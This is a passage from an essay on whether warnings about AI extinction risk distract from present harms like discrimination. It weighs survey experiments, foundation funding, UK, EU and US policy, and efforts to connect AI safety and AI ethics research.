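The distraction claim can be partly tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

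In the first experiment, people who read extinction stories rated AI's ability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. Their rating for immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, was also 0.18 points higher, though it should have been lower if the stories distracted people from those harms. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found an increase of 0.25 points for existential harm and no reliable change for immediate harms. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

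One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The third experiment measured perceived impact again with a larger sample, and the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. So the earlier result was probably a fluke, though the experiments can't exclude a small effect.

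The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This overstates the evidence. Participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the study can't show what years of coverage might do. They could also give every danger a high rating, whereas a legislator with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to prioritize. Either could worry about discrimination as much as before and still devote less time or money to it.

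There is little data on funding. The Ford Foundation increased its grants to two organisations that work on AI's present harms after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Its grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Joy Buolamwini, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three, or from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Its grant to Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. These figures are evidence against an immediate collapse in funding, but they come from one funder and can't show what the groups would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

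Safety papers do not obviously crowd out ethics papers either. Roytburg and Miller counted papers at 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,959 that used only ethics vocabulary and 2,874 that used only safety vocabulary. But safety researchers often publish outside conferences, so the count probably misses more safety work than ethics work.

### What governments have done

Government policy gives the critics more support. Three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with catastrophic or uncontrolled AI, and the other dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. Its stated priorities were national security and crime, which overlap only partly with fears of extinction.

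Europe fits the critics' account in a different way. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most powerful ones, began to apply in August 2025. The accompanying code of practice requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks of chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on that compulsory list. Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the bias checks for hiring and credit software, but it did so as part of a wider effort to simplify regulation, so the order of events doesn't show that fear of extinction caused the delay.

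American officials would probably have retreated from protections against discrimination even if nobody had worried about superintelligence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed discrimination, workers' rights and dangerous future models together, although O'Sullivan notes that its strongest obligations applied to the largest models. Donald Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. The officials who then retreated from disparate impact protections and backed the lawsuit against Colorado's AI law opposed those protections on principle.

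By December 2026, company leaders and governments were speaking openly about catastrophic risk. This makes the fear harder to dismiss as a fringe fantasy, but it also gives more importance to O'Sullivan's question about who benefits. A warning is more credible when the person giving it accepts rules that mean giving up money or power. An executive who asks for inspectors with the authority to stop a product meets that test, unlike one who asks only for public money to beat a rival. Critics of biased AI could also ask whether those inspectors may look for discrimination.

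### Cooperating without agreeing

Some researchers think the two camps can work together without settling which danger is worse. In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that people who separate the two sets of concerns miss many connections between them. Methods for explaining a model's decisions can help rejected applicants today and engineers supervising much more capable systems later. Rules adopted for present systems also create habits and institutions that future regulators will inherit.

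In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrow a legal idea for this purpose, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Suppose a bill would let independent auditors examine powerful models before release. One legislator wants them to look for bias against Black women, and another wants them to look for signs that a model deceives its developers. Both can vote for the bill. They will disagree again if the auditors have time for only one set of tests, so the agreement works best if the bill funds both.

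AI safety and AI ethics researchers currently have little contact. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of the collaborations they studied stayed within one field or the other. When they removed the 300 best-connected authors from the data, the figure rose to 90.5 per cent, which means much of the contact depends on relatively few people. About half of the authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields, so the separation isn't complete.

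In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how 3,555 papers on AI ethics or AI safety treat the other field. An AI model classified about 95 per cent as disengaged, meaning that they didn't seriously discuss it. A paper on a narrow technical problem has no particular reason to discuss the other field, so this figure is less worrying than it sounds. Of the remaining 163 papers, 32 attacked the other field's approach, 72 set the two approaches side by side without connecting them, and 59 tried to join them. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side's framing outright.

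Papers that engaged with the other field tended to mention discrimination more often than papers that didn't, but to offer methods for reducing it less often. Each difference was too small to be reliable on its own. If the pattern is real, safety researchers could be citing bias as a reason for concern while leaving ethics researchers to fix it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest several problems that need work from both fields. One is how safeguards affect each other. They cite a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups, much as the word filters described earlier removed African American Language. Another is that systems sharing the same parts may fail in the same way. Ten employers using one model may all reject the same applicant, and a single attack may work against ten power companies if they all use one model. Researchers could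 study both cases with similar methods.

People who fear extinction also have a practical reason to care about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in the story. Public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. A coalition that began with those subjects might win rules that also reduce the risk of extinction.

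Cooperation is hardest where a remedy for one danger increases the other. Open models, which anyone can download and change, are an example. They stop a few companies from controlling everything and let a community such as Te Hiku Media's build tools for its own language, but they also let a terrorist remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a copy once it is released. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that researchers in both fields have written about this conflict but still lack technical answers. A government that restricts open models to prevent a catastrophe will strengthen companies with closed models unless it also limits what those companies can do with them.
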